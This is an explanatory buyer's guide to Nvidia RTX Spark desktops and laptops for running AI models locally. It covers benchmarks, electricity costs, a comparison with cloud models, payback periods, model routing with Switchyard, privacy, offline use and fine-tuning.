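Hunt and Bowden (2026), in *ASUS ProArt GR1X review*, measured a bigger gain in one test: image generation was nearly 22% faster on the ASUS than on the laptop. If that means 22% more images in the same time, a picture that took a minute on the laptop would take about 49 seconds on the desktop. Few other jobs should gain as much from the extra power.

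Nvidia's 15% may assume a laptop that runs at its full 80 watts throughout. A laptop that gets too hot, or whose maker chose a lower limit, would fall further behind the desktop. If both chips drew their maximum power, the desktop would use 75% more power to run 22% faster, or about 43% more energy per image.

The desktops' CPU is hardly faster than the laptops'. In *The Era of the AI Super-Desktop Has Arrived*, Ackerman (2026) ran Geekbench 7 on the 128GB MSI. The table compares his scores with the leaked laptop results from August.

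| Geekbench 7 | Larger N1X, leaked laptop result | MSI desktop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 2,570 | 2,620 | 2% |
| All cores | 23,126 | 23,193 | 0.3% |

Geekbench runs in short bursts, which a laptop's cooling can handle easily, so compiling a big program for half an hour might show a larger difference between the desktop and the laptops. But a single core never needs close to 80 watts, so the desktop has the same weak single-core speed as the laptops, which slows emulated programs and many games.

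Text generation should not speed up much either. Prefill should gain more, and so should fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on the user's own examples. Nvidia promotes the desktops for fine-tuning. These jobs can run for hours, so steady cooling matters as much as the power limit.

The desktop runs games faster than the laptops, but not by a wide margin. Bithrey (2026) found in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me* that its graphics were faster than those of any laptop version. Ackerman's MSI ran Cyberpunk 2077 at 66 frames per second, at about 1,900 by 1,200 pixels with medium ray tracing and DLSS upscaling.

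With 4x frame generation on, Ackerman's frame counter rose to 220 frames per second. Only a quarter of those, or 55 per second, came from the game itself. That was 16% fewer than before, because generating the extra frames also takes GPU time.

### StorageReview's test with Qwen3.8-27B

StorageReview ran Qwen3.8-27B in the Q4_K_M format on four small desktops that cost less than $6,000 each. Voltgrid News collected the results. Two are RTX Spark desktops, one is Dell's 64GB GB10 machine, and the fourth is Corsair's FlexPrime V20C, which has a separate Intel graphics card, the Arc Pro B70.

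| Desktop | System and GPU software | One request (tokens per second) | Eight requests (total) | Time for one 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair V20C | Ubuntu Linux, SYCL | 19.8 | 35.4 | 51 seconds |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | Windows on Arm, CUDA | 13.1 | 40.0 | 76 seconds |
| MSI EdgeMesa | Windows on Arm, CUDA | 13.0 | 39.8 | 77 seconds |
| Dell GB10, 64GB | Nvidia's version of Ubuntu, CUDA | 11.0 | 35.3 | 91 seconds |

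The last column is the answer length divided by the speed for one request, so it assumes nobody else is using the machine. With eight requests at once, each gets only about five tokens per second on the ASUS and 4.4 on the Corsair.

All four machines ran llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, but the tests were not identical. The Dell and the Corsair received prompts of 8,192 tokens. StorageReview reported an answer length of 1,024 tokens for the Dell but gave none for the Corsair. It gave neither prompt nor answer lengths for the two Windows machines. This kind of chip takes several seconds to read an 8,192-token prompt. If the ASUS had shorter prompts and StorageReview counted the reading time, the ASUS would look faster than it is.

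The 19% gap between the ASUS and the Dell is therefore weak evidence that RTX Spark beats GB10. Faster memory could explain part of the gap. *Test ASUS ProArt GR1X. Komputer przyszłości, którego dziś prawie nikt nie potrzebuje* (Łysoń, 2026) lists the ASUS at up to 300 GB/s, 10% more than GB10's 273 GB/s. The close match between the ASUS and the MSI is more informative because StorageReview tested both with the same software. To run this model, a buyer can choose between them on price, ports and noise.

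The Corsair's lead with a single request is much too big to come from differences in prompt length. When StorageReview gave the Corsair and a 128GB Dell GB10 the same 8,192-token prompt length, the Corsair generated 19.8 tokens per second and the Dell 11.2. The Corsair's card has 608 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than twice as much as GB10. That bandwidth would in theory allow 37 tokens per second, so the card reached a little over half its limit, and better software could widen its lead.

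At $3,999.99, the Corsair is the better choice for one person who wants to run a model of this size and nothing bigger. It loses that advantage when a model doesn't fit in the card's memory, and a 128GB RTX Spark desktop can hold much larger ones.

The RTX Spark desktops were 13% faster than both the Corsair and the Dell when handling eight requests at once, because batching benefits from the N1X's strong arithmetic performance. That would suit a small office, but few households send eight requests at once.

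### The network and the ports

Both Walker and HardverFokusz.hu list 10-gigabit Ethernet, which carries up to 1.25GB per second. At that speed, copying a 72GB model from another machine at home takes about a minute, compared with nearly ten minutes over ordinary gigabit Ethernet. The other machine, its drive and the switch between them must be equally fast. A slower internet connection would still limit downloads.

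The MSI also has Wi-Fi 7, an HDMI 2.1 port and four USB-C ports, and can drive four screens. HardverFokusz.hu lists no USB-A port, so an older keyboard or a wireless mouse receiver may need an adapter. All the ports are on the back, which is tidy but awkward for memory sticks.

The ASUS has four USB-C ports, one of which is taken up by the power supply. Bithrey liked the machine overall but complained about its odd selection of ports. Hunt and Bowden found a design flaw that made them hesitate about the machine, so their review is worth reading before buying one.

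### What it costs to leave one on

TechPowerUp's *ASUS Announces Availability of the ProArt GR1X* reproduces a press release in which ASUS calls its desktop an "always-on home for local AI agents". Running the machine uses electricity, and the cost depends on its workload.

The table's figures are estimates for the ASUS. They are based on 180 watts under load, which is a reasonable ceiling for the whole machine because its power supply delivers that much. The idle figure of 20 watts is an assumption, near the top of the range that Fouquin measured on the Surface laptop prototype. The electricity prices, 18 US cents and 35 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, are also assumptions.

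| Use | Energy per year | At $0.18 | At €0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all year, always idle | 175 kWh | $32 | €61 |
| Four hours a day at 180 watts, idle otherwise | 409 kWh | $74 | €143 |
| Day and night at 180 watts | 1,577 kWh | $284 | €552 |

Each extra watt of continuous draw adds 8.76 kilowatt-hours a year, or about $1.60, so readers can adjust the figures for their own machine. Most owners will probably be near the middle row, because an agent that sorts email and runs a few scheduled tasks is idle most of the time.

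Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Buying the 64GB MSI costs €1,150 a year if it lasts four years, eight times the cost of the electricity in the middle row.

A lower power limit would save some electricity with little loss of speed. Phoronix, a site that tests hardware on Linux, compared three desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ chips in November. The GMKtec EVO-X2 averaged 80 watts on its processor's power sensor, and the other two averaged 105, according to Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X2 Power Draw* (2026). The GMKtec was only slightly slower. Owners of an RTX Spark desktop could look for a quieter or lower-power setting for overnight work, if the maker provides one.

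### Noise, restarts and remote access

A box of little more than a litre has to shed up to 140 watts of heat. MSI uses two fans, heat pipes and a vapour chamber, which is a flat sealed container that spreads the heat. Timm writes that this is supposed to keep the machine quiet. Small fans usually have to spin faster than large ones to move the same amount of air, so the machine will probably make some noise under full load.

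Unlike a laptop owner, a desktop owner can put the machine in another room. It still needs free air around it, because a closed cupboard would soon heat up, making the fans speed up or the chip slow down.

Windows is a bigger obstacle to running day and night. Microsoft releases security updates every month, and most of them require a restart. Users can set "active hours" of up to 18 hours a day during which Windows will not restart on its own. That leaves at least six hours, usually at night, when an unattended agent is likely to be working.

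A restart closes the agent and removes the model from memory. Reloading the model is quick, but the agent may lose a half-finished task unless it saves its progress. Many programs also start only after someone signs in, so the agent could stay off until its owner notices. Anyone who relies on an agent should test a restart to see which programs start by themselves, and should also turn off automatic sleep.

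Permission requests can also interrupt the agent's overnight work. If OpenShell blocks a connection and asks for approval while the owner is asleep, the task waits until they wake up. Approving everything in advance would avoid the delay but defeat the purpose of the sandbox.

MSI includes Windows 11 Pro, which gives the owner more control over updates than the Home edition. Unlike Home, it also lets the owner see and control the PC from another computer through Remote Desktop. When traveling, it is safer to connect through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the home network, because criminals constantly search the internet for PCs that accept Remote Desktop connections directly.

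Other computers in the house can send requests to a model on the desktop over the network, for example with PAIR, so nobody needs to see the desktop's screen to use the model.

### Compared with a DGX Spark

The closest rival is Nvidia's own DGX Spark, which has nearly the same chip. *DGX Spark as a daily driver* (daniel.lawrence.lu, 2026) is by an Nvidia employee who bought one with his own money for $4,000. By July the price had risen to $4,700, with 128GB of memory and 4TB of storage. The MSI with the same memory and storage costs €7,999 in Germany. In Britain it costs about £5,830 without VAT, still far more than the DGX Spark.

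ASUS's version of the DGX Spark, the Ascent GX10, cost $1,000 less than Nvidia's when ServeTheHome reviewed it. The reviewer also praised its cooling. Memory prices have risen during 2026, so buyers should check what both machines cost now.

The DGX Spark runs Linux, which suits a machine used as a server. HotHardware explains that Nvidia mainly intends people to use it from another computer through Nvidia Sync, which runs on Windows, Linux and macOS. The DGX Spark then doesn't have to use memory for a graphical desktop, a browser and an email program. It also has a much faster network chip for linking several machines to run one large model.

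For the extra money, buyers get Windows. An RTX Spark desktop can run Photoshop, Premiere and many games, and people who have never used Linux will find it easier to manage. Ackerman, a long-time reviewer of consumer technology, prefers it for that reason, though he adds that many AI developers would rather have Linux. Kampman (2026), in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ review*, asks readers how much they are willing to give up for Windows. Windows on a second machine is usually worth little to someone who already owns a good Windows PC and wants the new one only for AI, so the DGX Spark is the better buy for them.

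### Compared with AMD desktops and a Mac Studio

| Desktop | Memory | Price | Memory bandwidth | Native CUDA | x86 Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI EdgeMesa | 64GB | €4,599 with VAT | 273 to 300 GB/s | Yes | Emulated |
| MSI EdgeMesa | 128GB | €7,999 with VAT | 273 to 300 GB/s | Yes | Emulated |
| DGX Spark | 128GB | $4,700 in July | 273 GB/s | Yes | No, runs Linux |
| GMKtec EVO-X2 (AMD) | 128GB | $3,499.99 | 256 GB/s | No | Native |

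**AMD.** The GMKtec's price has risen from $1,999, but it is still the cheapest 128GB machine in the table. Like other machines with this AMD chip, it should generate text about as fast as RTX Spark but is slower at prefill and image generation. Electricity use is no reason to prefer either chip. In a Tom's Hardware test, a DGX Spark and an AMD machine each wrote 4,096 tokens with GPT-OSS-120B and used about the same energy per token at the start of a conversation.

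AMD's chips also run ordinary x86 Windows programs without emulation. ASUS's *ProArt GR1X Mini PC*, the product page for its RTX Spark desktop, promises "full native support" for Windows, which is true of Windows itself but not of every Windows program. An old accounting package or a printer with its own driver is more likely to work on AMD.

Some newer AMD desktops have more memory than any RTX Spark machine. *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field* (Amir, 2026) reported in October that models with AMD's Gorgon Halo chips already offered 192GB. The extra memory helps with very large mixture-of-experts models, but much less with dense ones. If the new chips had the same 256 GB/s memory bandwidth as the older AMD chip, a dense model with 150GB of weights would generate fewer than two tokens per second.

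CUDA is the best reason to pay more for Nvidia. Łysoń considers the ASUS a more natural choice than AMD or Apple for people who develop their own AI software with CUDA, TensorRT or Nvidia's data-processing libraries. Llama.cpp and similar programs for chatting with finished models also work on AMD and Apple chips.

Notebookcheck presents the ASUS ProArt GR1X as a rival to the Mac Studio, the compact professional desktop that Apple updated in August. A Mac Studio with as much memory bandwidth as the faster M5 Max should generate text about twice as fast as the ASUS. But the Mac cannot run CUDA programs, and someone who needs particular Windows programs would have to find Mac versions.

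### What reviewers made of the price

Reviewers generally liked the desktops but disliked their prices. Hunt and Bowden thought a significantly higher price offset the extra performance. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC benchmarks* called the machine brilliant after a week's use, but summed it up as "Power user heaven, wallet hell." Łysoń went further, describing the ASUS in his headline as a computer of the future that almost nobody needs today.

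Łysoń also argued that tokens per second is a poor measure of whether such a machine is worth buying. A computer that generates 15 tokens per second can be more useful than one that generates 40 if it has room for a larger model that solves a problem the smaller one gets wrong. He therefore built his own benchmark, which checks whether code works and tasks are done correctly, and measures how much correct work the machine finishes in a given time.

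By that measure, the 64GB desktops are hard to recommend to someone who already has a 64GB RTX Spark laptop. They can hold the same models and should generate text at about the same speed, so the owner would mostly be paying for faster image generation and a machine that stays at home.

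## When does a local model make sense instead of a cloud model?

For most people, a cloud model is better and cheaper than anything an RTX Spark laptop can run. The laptop pays for itself within a few years only if agents run on it for much of the day. Keeping files confidential, working offline and being free to modify the model are better reasons to run one locally.

### Do frontier models run locally?

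"Frontier" usually means the most capable current AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their frontier models private, so nobody can download Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra and run it on a laptop. When Nvidia talks about running frontier-class models locally, it means large open-weight models.

Delgado acknowledges that the most capable open models need more memory than a single RTX Spark machine has, and recommends linking eight DGX Sparks to run one of them, Meta's Muse Spark Open. At the July price of $4,700 each, the eight would cost $37,600, plus the price of the network switch that connects them.

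Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, on October 27. The table compares the two leading cloud models with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which tied for the highest score among models whose weights were already available.

| Model | Can users download it? | Intelligence Index v5 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
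|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 58 | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 57 | 42% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes, but it needs about 335GB at 4.85 bits | 32 | 28% | 13% |

FrontierCode tests agents on 132 coding tasks from open-source projects by judging whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. The gap is widest on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks on which most open-weight models scored below 10%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a less capable Anthropic model, scored 36 on the index, also ahead of DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since October.

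Open-weight models looked much closer to the leading model in the summer. In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the Qwen model "a truly astonishing model". The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 in version 5 of the index.

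One possible reason is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on. Another is that the new tests involve longer agent tasks, which small models may be worse at. Either way, a buyer who saw the August scores would probably expect too much from a local agent.

### The best models that fit

Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, which estimates each model's ability from its results on many tests and the difficulty of those tests. Its scores are on a different scale from the Intelligence Index. The November scores below come from the Artificial Analysis pages *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models*, *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models* and *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models*. Memory is calculated at 4.85 bits per weight, except for Bolt and GPT-OSS, which come in more compact formats.

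| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Progress Index | RTX Spark memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,700GB | 341 | Too large |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 335GB | 324 | Too large |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 109GB | 320 | 128GB, borderline |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 20GB | 306 | 32GB, tightly |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 16GB | 303 | 32GB |
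| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 73GB | 284 | 128GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 22GB | 269 | 48GB for comfort |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 60GB | 240 | 128GB |

The most expensive laptops improve answer quality surprisingly little. Qwen3.8-27B fits in 32GB and outscores both of the 120-billion-parameter models that Nvidia's advertising brings to mind, though those models generate text faster.

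Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could change that by letting a 128GB laptop run something close to the best open-weight models, if it works well with part of it stored on the drive. At 109GB, the model exceeds the 96GB that the laptop's GPU can use, so it needs stronger compression or another way to save memory. The software can save memory by leaving Engram, the model's lookup table of short text patterns, on the drive and reading only the rows it needs.

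The newest small model, Qwen4 35B-A3B, can also keep its table on the drive. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced it on December 4. With the table on the drive, the four-bit versions need 20.5 to 24.7GB of memory, according to Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*. That is too much for a 24GB RTX Spark laptop but fits easily in a 64GB one. In early December, Qwen4 tied with Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini for first place among small models in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

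Qwen4 is still far behind the best model on hard agent work. Unsloth lists its score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line tasks, as 21.2. The best model that Artificial Analysis tested on version 4.0 scored 67%. The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A laptop's answers could be worse than the index suggests for two reasons. The scores probably come from models that are less compressed than a laptop requires, and the highest scores require a lot of reasoning, which is slower on a laptop. Qwen3.8-27B scored 303 at its highest reasoning setting, 283 at its lowest and 262 with reasoning off. A cloud service generates about 51 tokens per second, while the laptop generates about 13 without speculative decoding, so its owner may choose a lower setting.

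### How long does the hardware take to pay for itself?

The 64GB ASUS ProArt P16 costs about $4,400 and the 128GB Surface about $5,900. Someone who would otherwise buy a $1,000 laptop pays about $3,400 more for the ASUS or $4,900 more for the Surface.

The saving depends on what the same model costs in the cloud. Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.8-27B at $0.47 per million tokens and GPT-OSS-120B at $0.16. These are blended prices, which average the price of the tokens a model reads with the higher price of those it writes. The table is based on three tokens read for each one written, a laptop drawing 100 watts, and electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The measured speeds are 13.1 tokens per second for one Qwen request, 40 for eight at once, and 55 for GPT-OSS-120B.

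| Use | Extra cost of the laptop | Same tokens in the cloud, per year | Electricity, per year | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B writes for one hour a day | $3,400 | $32 | $7 | About 130 years |
| GPT-OSS-120B writes for one hour a day | $4,900 | $46 | $7 | About 120 years |
| Eight Qwen agents, 2,000 working hours a year | $3,400 | $541 | $36 | About 7 years |
| Eight Qwen agents, day and night | $3,400 | $2,371 | $158 | About 1.5 years |

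Most people need less than an hour a day of continuous text generation, since they spend much of a chat reading and typing. The last row assumes unusually heavy use, with eight useful tasks running at every moment of the year, and its eight-request speed comes from a desktop with a higher power limit. The calculation also leaves out the time the laptop spends reading prompts, which makes the laptop look slightly better than it is.

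Running agents locally may save somewhat more than the table shows if they read far more than they write. A cloud company may charge for the whole conversation again at each step, usually with a discount for text it has already processed, while the laptop can keep that text in its KV cache for free. But cloud prices keep falling, and the laptop will be old long before most of these periods end.

The newer Qwen4 doesn't make running a model locally much more economical. It has three billion active parameters, a ninth of the 27 billion that the laptop has to read for each token with Qwen3.8-27B, so the laptop could at best generate nine times as many tokens per hour. But Qwen4 costs only about $0.05 per million tokens in the cloud, roughly a ninth of Qwen3.8-27B's price, so an hour of the laptop's output would be worth about the same at best.

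For someone who would buy the laptop anyway for video editing or games, only the extra memory is an AI expense, not the whole price difference. Going from 32GB to 128GB on a Surface costs $2,200, and that buyer would still need more than 50 years to recover it by using GPT-OSS-120B for an hour a day.

### What if the alternative is a leading cloud model?

The laptop looks like much better value when compared with the most expensive cloud models. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $10.04 per index task for Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting, and $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. At $10.04 each, 339 tasks would cost as much as the extra $3,400 for a 64GB laptop. Someone who runs two such tasks every working day would reach that total in about eight months.

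This comparison works only if the local model can do the same tasks, and it usually can't do the hardest ones. Someone who would accept the local model's quality could also choose a cheaper cloud model, or a cheaper setting of the same one. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task and scored 35 on the index, still above the best open-weight model then available. At that price, it would take about 3,500 tasks to match the cost of the laptop, or nearly seven years at two tasks per working day.

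The laptop also takes longer. If a task needs 50,000 tokens of reasoning and code, Qwen3.8-27B needs over an hour to write them at 13.1 tokens per second.

Many people pay for cloud models by monthly subscription rather than per token. $3,400 would cover about 14 years of a $20 plan, but only 17 months of a $200 plan. Someone on the $200 plan could therefore save money by switching to a local model, if they rarely need what the more expensive plan provides.

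### How Switchyard divides the work

Switchyard is a free, open-source program that sits between an agent and its local and cloud models and chooses one for each request. Nvidia, in *Route AI Agent Workloads Across Models with NVIDIA NeMo Switchyard*, describes four ways to choose:

- The LLM classifier has a language model judge what kind of task a request is. It picks a suitable model and normally stays with it for the rest of the session.
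- The stage router looks at what the agent has just been doing. Serious errors or a long, fruitless search send the next step to the stronger model, and steady editing with passing tests sends it to the cheaper one.
- The escalation router starts every conversation on the cheaper model. A judge follows the work and moves the session to the stronger model if the cheaper one keeps struggling.
- The prefill router first needs training on past tasks. It then uses a model's internal reaction to a prompt to predict which of the available models will answer correctly.

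When a router such as NeMo Switchyard chooses between models, the cheaper one can be the local model on an RTX Spark laptop. Routing takes little computing power, and Classmethod's *I tried NVIDIA's new LLM routing infrastructure NeMo Switchyard* found that it doesn't need a GPU. The post also describes a passthrough setting that sends every request to one fixed model. Someone who wants every request to stay on the laptop can use this setting with the local model.

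The best evidence on cost is a test by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. LangChain ran 145 multi-step tasks five times, with the escalation router choosing between Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Claude Opus 4.8. The router sent 7% of the calls to Opus. Compared with using Opus for everything, the total cost fell by 74% and accuracy fell by about six points.

Lightning has 30 billion parameters, so it could run on a 32GB laptop, which would also eliminate its share of the bill apart from electricity. But Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model, and a small model may handle customer-support dialogues and similar office tasks better than difficult programming. In a coding test by Cognition, which makes the Devin programming agent, routing between Opus 5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 saved only about 28% and lowered the score by 2.8 points.

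Nvidia chose to publish these results from its partners, and neither test used an RTX Spark laptop. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router* asks in its headline whether the program will make a difference. It could for a heavy user of cloud agents, since cutting a $200 monthly bill by 74% would save $148 a month and recover the laptop's extra $3,400 in 23 months. It would be worth checking first whether a small cloud model would save nearly as much without a new laptop.

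### What routing does to privacy

The four routers Nvidia describes choose between local and cloud models by difficulty, capability and cost. None checks for confidential information, so a hard question about a medical record is more likely to go to the cloud than an easy question about the weather.

Seven per cent of the calls can also carry far more than 7% of the data. When a cloud model takes over a half-finished task, the agent normally sends it the earlier conversation, which can include every file the local model has read. With the escalation router, this happens after a task has been running for a while, when the user may have assumed it was staying on the laptop.

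If the judge that chooses between the local and cloud models is itself a cloud model, it receives the text of every request it judges, even when it picks the local model. A small local judge avoids this. 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to release the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Decision in mid-December. It can decide whether a request needs a larger model or a person, and at about 5GB it would fit alongside a bigger model on most RTX Spark laptops.

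OpenShell can disguise personal details in outgoing requests, but a contract or an unpublished invention may be sensitive even if it contains no names. Someone with such files should turn off cloud routing rather than rely on OpenShell to protect them. Switchyard's server records which model handled each request and why, so its owner can check whether any text went to the cloud, but only after it has been sent.

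### What stays on the machine

If both the agent and the model run locally, the prompts, files and answers can all stay on the PC. Nvidia says in its setup guide for Hermes that this "keeps conversations and data private". The guide also describes an optional gateway for messaging the agent from a phone, for example with Telegram. With the gateway, the model still runs on the PC, but the questions and answers pass through the messaging company's servers.

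Web searches still leave the PC, and a search for a rare disease can reveal nearly as much to the search engine as the patient's medical file would.

Local data isn't automatically safe, either. Hermes stores a memory of earlier sessions on the machine. A thief who gets into the laptop, or a malicious program running on it, could read that memory and the original files. Using a local model keeps the data from a cloud model provider, but the owner becomes responsible for protecting it.

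### Offline use, usage limits and fixed versions

A local model works on a plane, on a remote building site or during an internet outage, if the owner downloaded it beforehand. It is best at tasks that use material already on the laptop, such as translating a document or fixing code. It is much less reliable for general questions, because it can't look anything up offline.

A laptop has no weekly usage limit, but its speed restricts how much it can produce. Writing one answer at a time without pause, Qwen3.8-27B would produce about 1.1 million tokens in 24 hours, which would cost roughly 50 cents at the blended cloud price. Having no usage limit is most useful for experiments, because a developer can leave a badly designed agent running in a loop all night without being charged for each token.

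Owners of a local model also decide when it changes. Downloaded weights stay the same, while a cloud company can update or withdraw a model, and carefully tested instructions may then stop working. Qwen4 is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to Qwen's model page, so people can modify it and use it commercially. Owners can also easily switch to a better model, so a laptop can become more useful after they buy it. Nvidia, for instance, plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027.

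Futurum Group's *Who Decides Which Model Runs?* describes Switchyard as Nvidia's bid to control the choice between models. Because the program is open source, users can change its rules, but anyone who accepts an agent's default settings lets someone else decide.

### Fine-tuning

Walker says RTX Spark owners can fine-tune models on their own examples with Unsloth's software, and Rastogi says they can fine-tune Liquid AI's small LFM3 models locally.

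Training needs much more memory than running a model. The usual method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the corrections to them and the running averages used to update them. Training a model with eight billion parameters this way therefore takes 128GB, the laptop's entire memory. Most people instead use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. It uses far less memory, so fine-tuning is practical on these machines.

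Futurum Group reports that CodeRabbit, which makes code-review software, improved its coding router by 34 points with a customised Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. But CodeRabbit did this on rented hardware in two hours for $85, so $3,400 would pay for 40 such jobs. Futurum Group also cautions that Nvidia's early partners all have strong machine-learning teams, and that Nvidia hasn't shown how well an ordinary company would do.

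Local fine-tuning makes sense mainly when the examples themselves are confidential, or when someone wants to learn by trying many small variations.

### Who should pay for it?

Software developers have the most uses for an RTX Spark machine. They can test CUDA programs, try out agents without paying per token, and let a local model handle routine edits. A leading cloud model is still better for difficult code, since an hour spent repairing a bad change costs more than the cloud tokens would have. For most developers, a 64GB laptop supplemented by a cloud model is a more sensible purchase than a 128GB laptop.

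Firms with confidential data have the strongest case for a local model, especially if a contract or regulator forbids them to send files outside the firm. A law office could search case files locally, even if the model is slower and less capable. But the firm doesn't need a powerful laptop for every employee. Those laptops would cost an extra $68,000 for 20 people, while the cluster of eight DGX Sparks costs $37,600 at July prices and can run much better models. Firms that are free to use the cloud should compare both options with a business cloud contract that restricts what the provider may keep.

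Creators usually care more about generating images and video than about the language model. They may generate 50 versions of an image or a clip before they like one, and each attempt on the laptop uses only time and electricity. Unreleased client work also stays on the machine. These are good reasons to use local AI on a laptop bought for rendering or video editing, but they hardly justify buying one for someone who edits only photos.

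An ordinary buyer who wants help with letters, homework and holiday plans is better off with a cheaper laptop and a cloud service. After testing the RTX Spark desktop, Tom's Guide's reviewer concluded that most people don't need to pay extra for AI hardware. Other reviewers recommend the laptops mainly to AI enthusiasts and to professionals who need the graphics power.

Anyone undecided can test Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen4 on a week of their own non-confidential tasks through a cloud service for a few cents. If the answers aren't good enough, running the same model on a laptop won't improve them.
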